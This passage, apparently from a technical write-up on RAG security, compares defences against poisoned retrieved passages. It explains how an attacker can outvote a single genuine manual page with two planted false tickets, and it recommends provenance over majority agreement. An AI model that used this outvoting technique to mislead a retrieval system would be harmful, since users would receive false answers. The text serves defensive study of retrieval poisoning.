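| Selection for diversity | Near-copies | Less agreement among genuine passages | Helps against copies, less against reworded poison |
| RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG | A minority of poisoned passages | A model call for each passage or group | Two poisoned passages outvote it |
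| RAGSentinel | A minority of poisoned passages | Extra model runs and the loss of at least half the passages | May discard it as an outlier |

Suppose only one page of the pump manual gives the warranty period, and the other nine retrieved passages don't mention it. An attacker needs just two false tickets to outvote that page. With one false ticket, the vote is tied, and ReliabilityRAG would use whichever passage ranks higher. Even without an attack, RAGSentinel could reject the manual page, because that page affects the smaller model differently from the nine irrelevant passages.

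Companies often keep a fact in only one official document, so this situation may be common in private collections. Provenance is more useful there than agreement between passages. If the system records that the page comes from the current manual and the two tickets come from customers, it can give the manual priority however many passages disagree with it. This is safe only if the attacker can't edit the manual.
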